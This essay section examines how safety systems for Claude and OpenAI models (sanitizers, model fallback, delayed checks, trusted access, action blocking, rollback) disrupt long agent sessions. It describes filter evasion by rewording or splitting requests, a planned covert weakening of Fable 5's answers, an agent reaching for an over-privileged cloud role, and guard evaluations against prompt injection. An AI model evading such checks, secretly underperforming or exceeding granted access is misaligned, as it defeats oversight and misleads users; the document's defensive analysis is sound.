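The remaining text can also be harmful. In questions about computer code on another benchmark, CommandSans correctly removed the malicious instructions but left the malicious code that came with them. The attack success rate only fell from 35.5% to 35%. A human expert also got past CommandSans by rewording a command as a compliance rule. A provider therefore can't treat text as harmless just because nothing in it looks like an order.

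Users can also split harmful content into innocent-looking pieces, as the simulated users did in the TrajSafe tests. A filter that reads the whole history may detect the combination, but removing only the latest piece leaves the rest available for the next attempt. Removing every piece could delete files the developer needs for other work.

If a sanitizer deletes three lines from an error log without leaving a marker, the developer's agent may spend an hour looking for a fault that those lines explained. The developer can't correct the mistake because she doesn't know about it. A sanitizer that rewrites the whole text, like the one Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested, could also introduce small changes, and in code a single wrong character can matter. A placeholder shows the agent that something is missing, and a short notice with the reason would let the developer decide whether to object.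 The notice doesn't need to repeat the removed text, and doing so could put the planted instruction back into the context.

Whether a cut can be undone depends on who has the original. The developer still has the log she pasted, and her agent can fetch a web page again if the page hasn't changed, though the filter will probably cut the same text again. A deleted answer may exist only on the provider's servers, and if the provider doesn't keep it, nobody can recover it. SPILLWAY keeps the text it removes to inform its later decisions, not to let the user restore it. A system built for recovery would store the original outside the model's context, record where it made each cut, and let an authorised person put the text back.

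Keeping the original is sometimes wrong, because the saved copy still contains the sensitive text, such as a patient's phone number. If the developer has the log on her own machine, the provider can delete its copy and she loses nothing. If the provider has the only copy, it could keep the text briefly, with restricted access, so that she has time to appeal before it is permanently deleted.

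## Moving the conversation to a weaker model or a slower check

Fallback leaves every message in place and has a weaker model answer, so it doesn't require finding the offending line, as a redacting filter does. This approach relies on the assumption that the danger of an answer depends partly on which model wrote it. An older model's attack code is less likely to work, and an attacker could have got the same help before the new model came out. The provider can therefore still give a flagged user an answer and withhold only the new model's abilities. With a slower check, the user keeps the strong model but waits while a second system inspects its answer.

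### What happens when Claude switches models

Suppose the developer's agent is running on Claude Opus 5.5 when she asks for the attack at turn 140. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the cyber classifier stops the request and the software reruns it on Opus 4.8 in the same conversation. A notice tells her that the model has changed, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The model picker stays on Opus 4.8 for the rest of the conversation unless she changes it.

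The replacement model depends on the subject. The table combines these rules with those for Fable models in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

| Flagged subject | From Fable 5 or 5.1 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Building frontier AI models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No switch |

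A virologist therefore loses less capability than the developer does. Anthropic lets Opus 5 take over biology questions because it considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to dangerous discoveries. Opus 5 and 5.5 block requests that try to extract a model's internal reasoning instead of passing them to another model.

The older model has its own safety systems and can also refuse, so the developer could end up with a weaker model and still have no attack code.

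At turn 141 she might reselect Opus 5.5 for help with something ordinary, such as a date format. The classifier rereads the history, so her request at turn 140 may send her back to Opus 4.8. She may keep the stronger model if she edits the flagged message, unless something older, such as a log file, triggered the classifier.

With automatic switching off, the conversation pauses until the user edits the message or manually sends it to a weaker model. If the user is at the keyboard, the pause takes perhaps a minute and prevents the weaker model from working on the task automatically. During an unattended overnight job, the agent does nothing until the user returns. Anthropic's default of switching automatically suits unattended jobs better, although a user who is asleep is also the least likely to see the notice of the switch.

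### What carries over in the API

For customers who call the models from their own programs, fallback is off until they configure it. They can let Anthropic choose the replacement for each category or name up to three models, in order. If the replacement is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the original refusal stands. The setting also doesn't cover model calls made from inside a tool. If the company behind the developer's coding tool set up fallback only for the main agent, a subagent could still return a refusal and no work.

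A second model that takes over a streamed answer halfway doesn't receive everything the first model had produced.

| Part of the unfinished answer | Available to the second model as it finishes | Stays in the history for later turns |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning | No | No |
| Request to run one of the customer's own tools | No | No |
| Use of a tool that Anthropic runs, with its result | No | Yes |
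| Use of a tool that Anthropic runs, with no result | No | No |

The behaviour described in the fourth row could cause problems. If the first model has run a web search and is halfway through summarising the results when the switch happens, the second model has to finish the summary without seeing them. The results become available again only on the next turn.

The API also puts a marker where one model's output ends and the other's begins. The customer's program has to send the marker back in the same place. If the program loses or moves it, the API rejects any request that contains reasoning from both sides of the switch.

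The larger loss is reasoning from earlier turns. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, the permitted replacements for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and neither can read those models' encrypted reasoning. So Opus 4.8 would take over at turn 140 with the messages from the previous 139 turns but not the reasoning behind them. However, Anthropic's ready-made retry software leaves the encrypted reasoning in the saved conversation, so the stronger model should be able to read it again if it resumes the conversation and nobody has altered the earlier messages.

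After a fallback, the API stores a record of which model answered for about an hour. During that time, later requests in the conversation go straight to the weaker model if they have fallback turned on, so the customer doesn't pay for an attempt that would probably fail again. To recognise the conversation, Anthropic stores a hash, a short code computed from the messages, rather than the messages themselves. The routing isn't guaranteed, so any later request may still go to the stronger model.

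Harmless requests also go to the weaker model during that hour, and the user may not be able to tell. The API doesn't insert its marker on those turns because no model has declined anything. The response still includes the name of the model that wrote it, but a customer's program that looks only for the marker would show the user only the first switch. If the flagged text stays in the history of a ten-hour job, the stronger model could decline again each time the hour runs out, and the weaker one would do nearly all of the remaining work.

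Switching also costs money. Anthropic keeps a processed copy of a long conversation, called a prompt cache, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation at every turn. Writing the cache costs more than reading it, and each model needs its own. A switch at turn 140 would make the customer pay to cache ten hours of work a second time if Anthropic didn't refund the difference through a credit. Anthropic's own fallback applies the credit automatically. Customers who write their own retry get a code with the refusal and have five minutes to use it, on an otherwise identical request. The credit covers the move to the weaker model, so the customer presumably pays for any new caching when the conversation moves back.

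Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before producing any output, to make large-scale attempts to bypass its safeguards more expensive. As of September 2026, it charged only in categories where it had measured few false positives: biology, frontier AI development and attempts to extract reasoning. It did not charge for cyber requests refused before any output, so it evidently expects to refuse people like the developer wrongly more often than people in the other categories.

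Fallback preserves the text of a session very well. The developer keeps her messages and files, and if the original model could still read her explanation of why the allergy module loads first, Opus 4.8 can read it too. But she loses some capability. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Fortune when Fable 5 came out that it performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8 and other leading models. The developer also loses some consistency, which is harder to measure. Two models may structure code differently or interpret the same instruction differently, and a colleague who opens the files next month won't see a label showing which model wrote each function.

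### OpenAI's rerouting

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router in ChatGPT that switched models when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, such as a user's acute distress. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said that the router worked message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The new model was generally not a weaker one, but a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI thought would handle such conversations with more care. Many users objected because they had chosen a model for its manner and lost it halfway through a personal conversation. ChatGPT's models have changed several times since then, and the routing may have changed too.

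Routing single messages disrupts a long session less than Anthropic's approach, because the next ordinary message can go back to the original model. But the tone may shift back and forth during the conversation.

Cybersecurity routing came next. On 5 February, OpenAI announced in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) that it might automatically send some requests with elevated cyber risk from its new coding model to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the two-stage monitor behind the routing. A fast classifier flags anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then classifies it as low-risk work, high-risk work with both good and bad uses, or plainly harmful.

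OpenAI tested the second stage on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline cases and attacks that had fooled an earlier version. It caught 77.8% of the prompts and 88.8% of the replies that it should have caught. But only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the replies it flagged belonged in the high-risk or harmful groups. The company had knowingly accepted false alarms to catch more dangerous material. In everyday traffic, the share of correct flags could be higher because borderline cases are rarer, or lower because dangerous requests are rarer too. Even with the false alarms, the monitor missed 132 cases that hired testers found in 2,151 hours of looking for gaps.

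A week after the launch, a subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, posted a complaint on Hacker News, a programmers' forum (*Ask HN*, 2026). The subscriber describes working with GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning and noticing in the afternoon that it had become much slower and felt different. They turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had written the response. The switching later resumed, even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI.

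Codex apparently didn't notify users of such switches at that time. A post in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* reproduces what appears to be an OpenAI statement that the company planned to add notifications for rerouted users. The same poster complained that false cybersecurity triggers were locking people out. Another user said that a bug had wrongly flagged some people and that OpenAI had since fixed it. One log isn't enough to tell how many users the problem affected.

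A subscriber who reads logs professionally can find out which model answered, but most people would notice only that the agent had got worse. They might spend an afternoon rewriting their instructions or looking for a fault in their own code. With Anthropic's notice and label, they would at least know to ask about the change of model.

That route no longer exists for ChatGPT subscribers, because OpenAI has withdrawn both models from Codex on its ChatGPT plans, according to the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*. The method is still in use. According to an OpenAI troubleshooting guide that covers its GPT-6 models, a safety system may block, slow or reroute a request, and the user may see a message about the switch to a fallback model.

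### Holding the answer until a check finishes

What OpenAI calls additional safety checks can slow replies about cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI described the checks for two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, in Codex and the API, and planned to extend them to ChatGPT. When a request or reply triggers one, Codex displays a message that the check may take extra time. The reply continues if it passes; otherwise, the user sees a notice that OpenAI can't show the content.

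For a user who passes the check, a delay does less damage than any switch to another model. The same model answers, with its reasoning and the conversation history intact, and the user doesn't have to do anything. Someone in a hurry can retry the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model that doesn't use these checks. OpenAI promises that this control will never switch models silently, so the user chooses whether to wait or use the less capable model.

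A delay becomes a serious problem when it affects many requests. If an account sends many requests that OpenAI's systems consider potentially risky, the checks can temporarily apply to every request from that account to Sol or Terra, whatever the subject. Suppose each check takes 20 seconds and the developer's agent calls the model 600 times in a day (both numbers are invented). The checks would add 3 hours and 20 minutes in total, though a single one would hardly bother her. Under the plan for ChatGPT, activity in Codex could also slow down her ordinary chats.

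The account-wide checks expire once a user's recent activity no longer meets OpenAI's criteria and the temporary period ends. OpenAI doesn't state how long that period lasts, and new activity that looks risky can extend it. The checks should end soon for a web developer who asks about one security flaw, but a penetration tester, whose job is to break into systems with the owner's permission, could extend them every working day. Giving a response a thumbs-down sends OpenAI feedback but doesn't lift the checks.

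OpenAI wrote this description for the GPT-5.6 launch. Its guide for the GPT-6 models still lists slowed requests, so some version of the checks probably remains in use, though the rules may differ.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Every fallback from a Claude model is now supposed to come with a notice, but one of Fable 5's safeguards began without one. Anthropic described it in a paragraph of the system card, a 319-page safety report published with the model on 9 June 2026. Fable would still answer requests to help develop frontier language models, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But few people build the systems that train large models, so those few might have met the limits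 every day.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguard. People can see when a visible safeguard fires and keep trying until something gets past it, so it has to be made robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

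This argument is reasonable when applied to attackers, since hiding a safeguard takes away the feedback that makes probing easy, at least until someone compares Fable's answers with another model's. But it is a poor argument when applied to everyone else, because a researcher whom the classifier wrongly flagged would have had no way of knowing and so couldn't have complained. Without those complaints, Anthropic would have lost its best source of information about whether false positives really were few.

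Hidden weakening can also ruin a long session. Suppose a researcher asks at turn 30 how to divide a training job among a thousand processors. A visible refusal would deprive the researcher of one answer. If the model instead deliberately gives a mediocre design without saying so, the design looks like its best work, and the next hundred turns build on it. When the results disappoint, the researcher may conclude that the whole method is bad. Going back to an earlier version wouldn't help much, because the researcher wouldn't know that the problem started at turn 30.

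Some critics objected to the secrecy, and others to the restriction itself. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, complained that Anthropic had taken away his access to the best tools "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the case that AI safety is an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead an Anthropic project on AI scientists, feared that the restriction would hold back people developing AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

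Within two days, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, with a reason for the refusal in the API. This change addresses the secrecy but does nothing for Howard or Neyshabur. Willison thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals altogether.

Anthropic has kept the category, which now covers Opus 5.5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The company describes the affected work as narrow. For the Fable models, it includes distributed training systems, AI chip design and low-level code for certain non-standard chips. Anthropic says in its API documentation that a flagged request could help develop competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict. That wording gives some support to the critics who suspected a business motive, though a company can have both business and safety motives for the same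 rule.

### Trusted access for specialists

All of these measures assume that the provider doesn't know who the developer is. Trusted-access programmes let her prove who she is so that the provider can apply looser safeguards to her work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the need for such programmes with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a defender or an attacker.

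The approach also makes sense statistically, because attackers should be even rarer among people who have proved their identity and stated a professional purpose than among users in general. A flag is therefore even weaker evidence of an attack, and the provider gives up little protection by ignoring more of them. However, an attacker may slip through the vetting, a risk OpenAI acknowledges in its system card, or steal a vetted person's account.

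The scheme has become stricter as the models have improved. In February 2026, an individual could apply by verifying their identity. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI divided the work into two tiers. The lower tier covered most defensive jobs, such as reviewing code and analysing malware. The higher tier required stronger checks on the user and covered penetration testing and "controlled validation", which is roughly what the developer wants to do. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak, with tiers named Blue and Red. An individual needs a paid plan, tighter account security and at least one physical security key, a small device that confirms a login. The key makes sense because a stolen Daybreak account would be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one. Organisations apply through a separate process.

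OpenAI says approval for Daybreak Blue applies only to a particular person or service, organisation, project, model and product. Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but Blue approval changes nothing on Astra, OpenAI's strongest line, which keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red access.

Anthropic's cyber programme has a similar gap. Organisations already approved for looser safeguards on Opus 4.8 can get them on Opus 5 too, but the programme doesn't include Opus 5.5. If the hospital's software firm had joined, the developer could have used a more permissive model or a more capable one, but not one that was both. Fallback imposes the same trade-off, but under the programme she would know about it before starting and could plan her day around it. Biologists may do better, since Anthropic's programme for life sciences offers verified organisations its most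 capable models for internal research.

OpenAI's systems can block, slow or reroute requests even from approved specialists. Specialists can also lose their approved status through no fault of their own. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue users after correcting a fault in its verification process, then apologised and invited them to reapply, without promising approval. Support staff cannot override a verification decision. Losing trusted access does not delete the account or its chats, which limits the damage to a session.

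People without an employer, or in a region where Daybreak isn't available, may not get that far. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) relayed a 404 Media report from November about people who use coding agents to take apart the software in their own gadgets. Claude Code users ran into safety checks when they tried to decompile programs (turn them back into readable code). Some Codex users, including one who had been studying Samsung televisions, received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse". An OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental", said Codex users are allowed to do this work, and promised a fix. Some researchers who investigate what household devices send back to their manufacturers are moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's classifiers.

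## Blocking one action of an agent and undoing what it did

Switching models or delaying a reply affects what the user reads. An agent also changes files, databases and accounts as it works, so a safety system that interrupts it can leave those changes half finished.

Suppose the hospital later lets the developer's agent work on its live patient-record system. The agent has to move the allergy records of 10,000 patients from an old table to a new one, in ten batches. For each batch, it copies 1,000 records and then deletes the originals. After the sixth batch, a classifier ends the session. The prescriptions module still reads the old table, which no longer lists any allergies for 6,000 patients, so a doctor could prescribe penicillin to a patient with a life-threatening allergy to it. Patients would have been safer if the agent had finished the job or never started it.

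Blocking a single action is less disruptive than stopping the agent, because the agent keeps running and can finish or reverse what it began. But a block doesn't undo the steps that have already run. Someone has to reverse those, and some can't be reversed.

### How auto mode handles a block

According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode by default blocks changes to live systems, mass deletion of cloud storage, and irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. It allows the agent to delete jobs it created earlier in the session. When a command would discard uncommitted changes to the code, Claude Code first checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

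The agent receives a block as the result of its command, usually with the name of the rule the command broke. Anthropic adds an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task and not to work around the block. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account, although a role that could only read billing data would have been enough, and the classifier blocked it.

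The user can override many blocks, but the approval has to be specific. Telling Claude "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block, because it doesn't name the branch whose history the command would overwrite. An approval normally covers one action, so the classifier will block the next one of the same kind.

Users can also forbid actions in conversation, for example by telling Claude not to deploy anything until they have reviewed it. This is less reliable in a long session because the classifier finds such instructions by rereading the transcript. If the software has condensed the early turns into a summary, an instruction from turn 5 may be gone by turn 140. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for any prohibition that must hold.

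After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand. Approving the action in question switches auto mode back on.

The treatment of subagents is milder. When a subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work. If the classifier flags the work, the system adds a warning to the subagent's report instead of discarding it, so the main agent keeps the results along with a notice to check them.

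### Unattended runs

Claude Code originally ended unattended overnight runs at either limit because nobody was there to approve anything. Anthropic has since changed this. According to its current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working.

This preserves more of the session but removes a safeguard. Anthropic had introduced the limits partly to catch an agent that kept trying to do something the user wouldn't want, and without them such an agent can now keep trying for hours.

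Users also have to choose auto mode for these runs. Otherwise, recent versions of Claude Code start them in manual mode and deny any action that needs approval unless a rule or the customer's own program approves it. For ordinary sessions that people leave unattended, Anthropic added a setting in November 2026 that denies an action instead of waiting for someone to answer a prompt, so the agent can continue with the rest of the job.

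### Human reviewers against the classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison between auto mode and people approving actions by hand. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

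The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89.0%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught only six that the classifier had let through, so adding a tester's review to the classifier's would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

People also blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. By turn 140, the developer would be well past 50 prompts.

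Anthropic was testing its own product, and the conditions may have made people look worse at reviewing commands than they are. The testers had nothing to lose in an artificial environment, whereas a developer responsible for a hospital's database might read more carefully. Real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous ones they approve.

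The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do read rarer, more substantial requests. Their attention matters for the three-block rule, which hands control to the same kind of reviewer who missed 86% of the dangerous commands. Reviewers may give more attention to a prompt that follows three blocks than to the fiftieth routine one, but the experiment only tested prompts in the ordinary flow of work.

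The planted commands were also easier to catch than many real ones. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the PR's history.

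Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each on a scale from 0 to 10:

- **0:** a fully reversible change confined to the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file.
- **7:** serious damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from its database.
- **10:** irreversible, company-wide harm, such as leaking all of a company's source code.

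Harm rated 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The scale also combines how far a harm spreads with whether anyone can undo it, which often but not always go together. The hospital might recover deleted database rows from a backup within minutes, but no one can undo the leak of a diagnosis, even though it harms only one patient.

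### Ending the run or giving feedback

Auto mode depends on the agent responding well when an action is blocked. Three research teams have tested this idea, mostly in cases where the agent may already have read planted instructions and be about to obey them.

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model that examines each proposed tool call along with the history. It judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the action is linked to an attack and whether the action is safe. They tried the guard in two systems. LlamaFirewall ends the run when it detects a problem, while the other system gives the guard's analysis to the agent, which then chooses its next step.

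In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard called Tri-Guard to give one of three verdicts: proceed, update or refuse. With an "update" verdict, the guard instructs the agent to drop the harmful part of its plan and keep the user's task, and the agent gets up to three attempts.

*HARDE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the safeguard into a trigger that selects actions to check, a monitor that judges them, and a feedback module that guides the agent after a block. Another AI model improved these parts one at a time, using sample attacks. The table gives one set of results from each team.

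| Test | Safeguard | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSafe: GPT-4o on AgentDojo | None | 56% | 27% |
| | Ends the run | 1% | 21% |
| | Gives feedback | 1% | 43% |
| Tri-Guard: average of four models on Agent Security Bench | None | 74% | 28% |
| | Untrained guard with three verdicts | 5% | 26% |
| | Tri-Guard | 10% | 69% |
| HARDE: DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AgentDyn | None | 13% | 93% |
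| | Untuned monitor | 0% | 14% |
| | Tuned safeguard | 0% | 95% |

The three tests used different attacks and agents, so only comparisons within each test are meaningful.

ToolSafe gives the most direct comparison between ending an agent's run and giving it feedback. Both systems prevented almost every attack, but the agent completed twice as many tasks with feedback. It also completed more than with no safeguard, presumably because the attacks no longer diverted it from the user's task. The comparison is imperfect because the system that ended runs also had an extra input filter. The advantage of feedback was much smaller on Agent Security Bench when attacks arrived in tool results (49% of tasks completed, against 47%).

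More detailed feedback also helped. In a test with another agent, attacks succeeded 26% of the time when the agent saw only a safety rating and 7% when it saw the guard's full analysis.

Tri-Guard's feedback rarely led to long exchanges between the guard and the agent. A sample of 12,075 checks produced 1,885 revision requests, 93% of which ended after one more attempt. But training made the guard less cautious. The share of completed tasks rose from 26% to 69%, while about twice as many attacks succeeded. This trade-off may be worthwhile for an agent that sorts files, but not for one that can send money.

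Results from a system's own designers may not carry over to other settings. Mou and colleagues, who designed ToolSafe, reported that agents using it completed 19% to 58% of tasks on Agent Security Bench. When Sun and colleagues tested it with three other agents on the same benchmark, the agents completed 1.5% to 16%. The agents and the wording of the attacks differed, which may explain much of the gap.

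In the HARDE test, the untuned monitor also sent feedback after a block, but it blocked so many actions that the agent finished few tasks. Feedback can't help an agent finish a task if the monitor also blocks the safe alternatives.

When Liu and colleagues removed the feedback module on SHADE-Arena, a harder benchmark, the share of runs that were both safe and successful fell from 50% to 15%. The safeguard still prevented 92% of attacks, compared with 98% before, so the module mainly helped to save the user's task. But SHADE-Arena has only 17 cases, and three of those were used for tuning, so the drop in safe and successful runs amounts to about five tasks.

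### Why single decisions don't predict whole runs

Blocking an agent's action changes what it does next, so a classifier's accuracy on single actions doesn't determine how many harmful actions get through. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves this with two imaginary agents that behave identically when nothing blocks them. The classifier is equally accurate on both, but after a block, one agent stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. The second agent therefore needs more intervention to stay safe, yet no amount of data on the classifier's accuracy or on unblocked runs could tell the two apart.

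The same arithmetic that makes false alarms add up applies to missed dangers. Suppose a classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands, as auto mode's did in the tester study. If an agent drops a dangerous plan after one block, the plan has an 11% chance of succeeding. If the agent instead makes three attempts, and the chance is the same each time, the probability that at least one gets through is:

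1 − 0.89³ ≈ 30%

After twenty attempts it is about 90%. In an interactive session, the three-block rule would bring in the user long before then, but an unattended run now continues. The real risk could be lower, because the classifier sees the earlier commands and may recognise a pattern, or higher if the agent learns from each refusal which wording to avoid.

The tester study doesn't settle this, since it measured one decision on one planted command and no agent had to respond to the block.

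Ray measured whole runs instead. A small agent attempted 949 AgentDojo cases on its own and again with each of two gates, which are models that can block its actions. The stricter gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. The lighter gate blocked 12% of calls, and successful attacks fell to 30, a drop that could be due to chance.

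Ray also compared the same 389 cases with and without each gate. With the lighter gate, 29 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent and 22 succeeded only when it was present. The stricter gate did much better, with 34 succeeding only in its absence and 5 only in its presence. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes later behaviour, but some may reflect the ordinary variation between a model's runs of the same task. In either case, counting the attacks that a gate stops in recorded runs would overstate its benefit, because that count leaves out the attacks that succeed only when the gate is present.

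### What rewinding restores

When a block comes too late, the user can try to undo what the agent did. Suppose the developer realises at turn 140 that the agent has been taking the wrong approach since turn 120. Claude Code's rewind menu lets her restore the files, the conversation or both. If she restores only the conversation, the new code stays but the model loses the turns that explain it. If she restores only the files, the conversation still describes changes that no longer exist.

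She can also summarise everything since turn 120, which frees space in the context without changing the files. According to Anthropic, the original messages stay in the transcript, so summarising is easier to recover from than deletion.

Rewinding skips files that are links to other files, as well as the shell commands and subagent edits mentioned earlier. It also normally ignores changes the developer made by hand outside Claude Code.

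*Revisable by Design* (2026) describes the general difference that these gaps reflect. Software can always restore an agent's earlier context by cutting off the later turns, but it can restore the outside world only if the agent's actions allow it.

Rewinding a session can remove the agent's record of an action without undoing the action. If the agent pays an invoice at turn 130 and the developer rewinds to turn 120, the payment stands but the agent has no record of it and may pay again. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) cites a system called ACRFence that records irreversible effects to limit such repeats.

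Restoring a file exactly to its earlier state can destroy good work done since then. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, simulated a later edit by someone else, and then tried to undo the agent's change. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit every time. Another method merged the versions, removing the agent's change and keeping the later one when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

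Databases had the same problem. If an agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it, deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the row. Git's undo had a different flaw. During an unfinished merge of two versions of the code, it restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. Git is still the best protection the developer has, but its undo commands don't work in every situation.

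### Restoring, compensating or neither

How much freedom an agent should have depends partly on what would happen if it made a mistake. Some actions are restorable, meaning everything can be returned to its earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for this: someone must have saved the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. An edit to a private file with a saved copy meets all three, while an edit to a public web page may fail the last one within seconds.

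Other actions are compensable, meaning that their effects can be offset but not erased. A refund returns the money from a payment, but the customer may still lose a fee and a few days' use of the money, so both sides have to accept an imperfect result. The option to compensate can also expire. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that every online service state in its reply to the agent whether the action can be undone and by what deadline.

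Leaking a secret can't be undone or compensated for. If the agent publishes a password, the hospital can change it to prevent further use, but nobody can take back what an intruder has already read. If the agent publishes a patient's diagnosis, the hospital doesn't have even that remedy, because a diagnosis can't be changed the way a password can.

The restorable class may be small. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. They labelled 333 as having no lasting effect and judged the other 203 to be restorable (31), compensable (18), hard to recover from (39) or irreversible (115). They made these draft labels with AI assistance, and the counts don't reflect how often agents use each tool. One of the two later reviewed 148 of the ratings, including all 31 restorable ones, again with AI help. He left only two tools in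 the restorable class. He made 67 ratings more severe and six less severe, so the draft labels may be too optimistic.

The class can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Fetching a web page is usually harmless, but an agent that has just read private data could leak some of it in the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats such a request as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. In recorded runs where they could link an attack to a specific action, this rule would have paused all 29 of those actions, while a simpler rule that paused only changes would have paused 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have produced 1,904 approval requests, nine more than the simpler rule. Either rule would have interrupted each harmless run about 1.6 times on average, which is a lot if people stop reading the prompts.

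### Building undo into the tools

Database researchers worked on a similar problem in the 1980s. A method called a saga splits a long job into smaller steps and pairs each step with an action that compensates for it. If the job fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order. For a trip booking, it might cancel the hotel and then the flight.

*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that adapt this idea to AI agents. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the job. STRATUS saves the state before each group of changes and keeps a list of what the agent has done. A separate undo agent reverses a group if a severity measure shows that it should not be kept.

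However, a language model can write a faulty compensating action, and some compensating actions can't be written afterwards because the information they need is gone, as when an agent has deleted a database. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore builds each tool in three parts. The first saves whatever an undo would need, the second performs the action, and the third can reverse it. Emails and payments can't be reversed, so when several agents work together, the software holds these actions back until the agents earlier in the order have committed their changes. Once a session commits, the software deletes the saved copies and can no longer use them to undo the session's actions.

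Few systems can undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that undoing external effects was rarer still. Until more tools support undo, an interface can at least keep users from assuming that every step can be undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a rollback screen that previews which steps it would restore and marks those it can't.

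### A safe stopping point for the hospital

Planning can make an interruption harmless. For example, the developer could have the agent move the allergy records in five steps instead of ten batches. The third step would use a transaction, a group of changes that the database applies all together or not at all.

| Step | If the agent stops here | How to undo the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save a copy of the old table and check that it restores | Nothing has changed | No undo needed |
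| 2. Create a new table, and save every new or changed allergy in both | The prescriptions module still reads the complete old table | Stop writing to the new table and delete it |
| 3. Copy the remaining records in one transaction | The database either has the full copy or discards the unfinished one | Empty the new table and repeat |
| 4. Compare the tables, then switch the prescriptions module to the new one | Both tables are complete | Switch back |
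| 5. A week later, delete the old table | The module reads the complete new table | Restore the saved copy and add the changes made since |

Wherever a safety system interrupts this job, the prescriptions module has a complete list of allergies. If a classifier blocks the final deletion, the hospital loses only some disk space while the developer decides whether to approve it. She also has one important deletion to review instead of ten, so it should be easier to give it her full attention.

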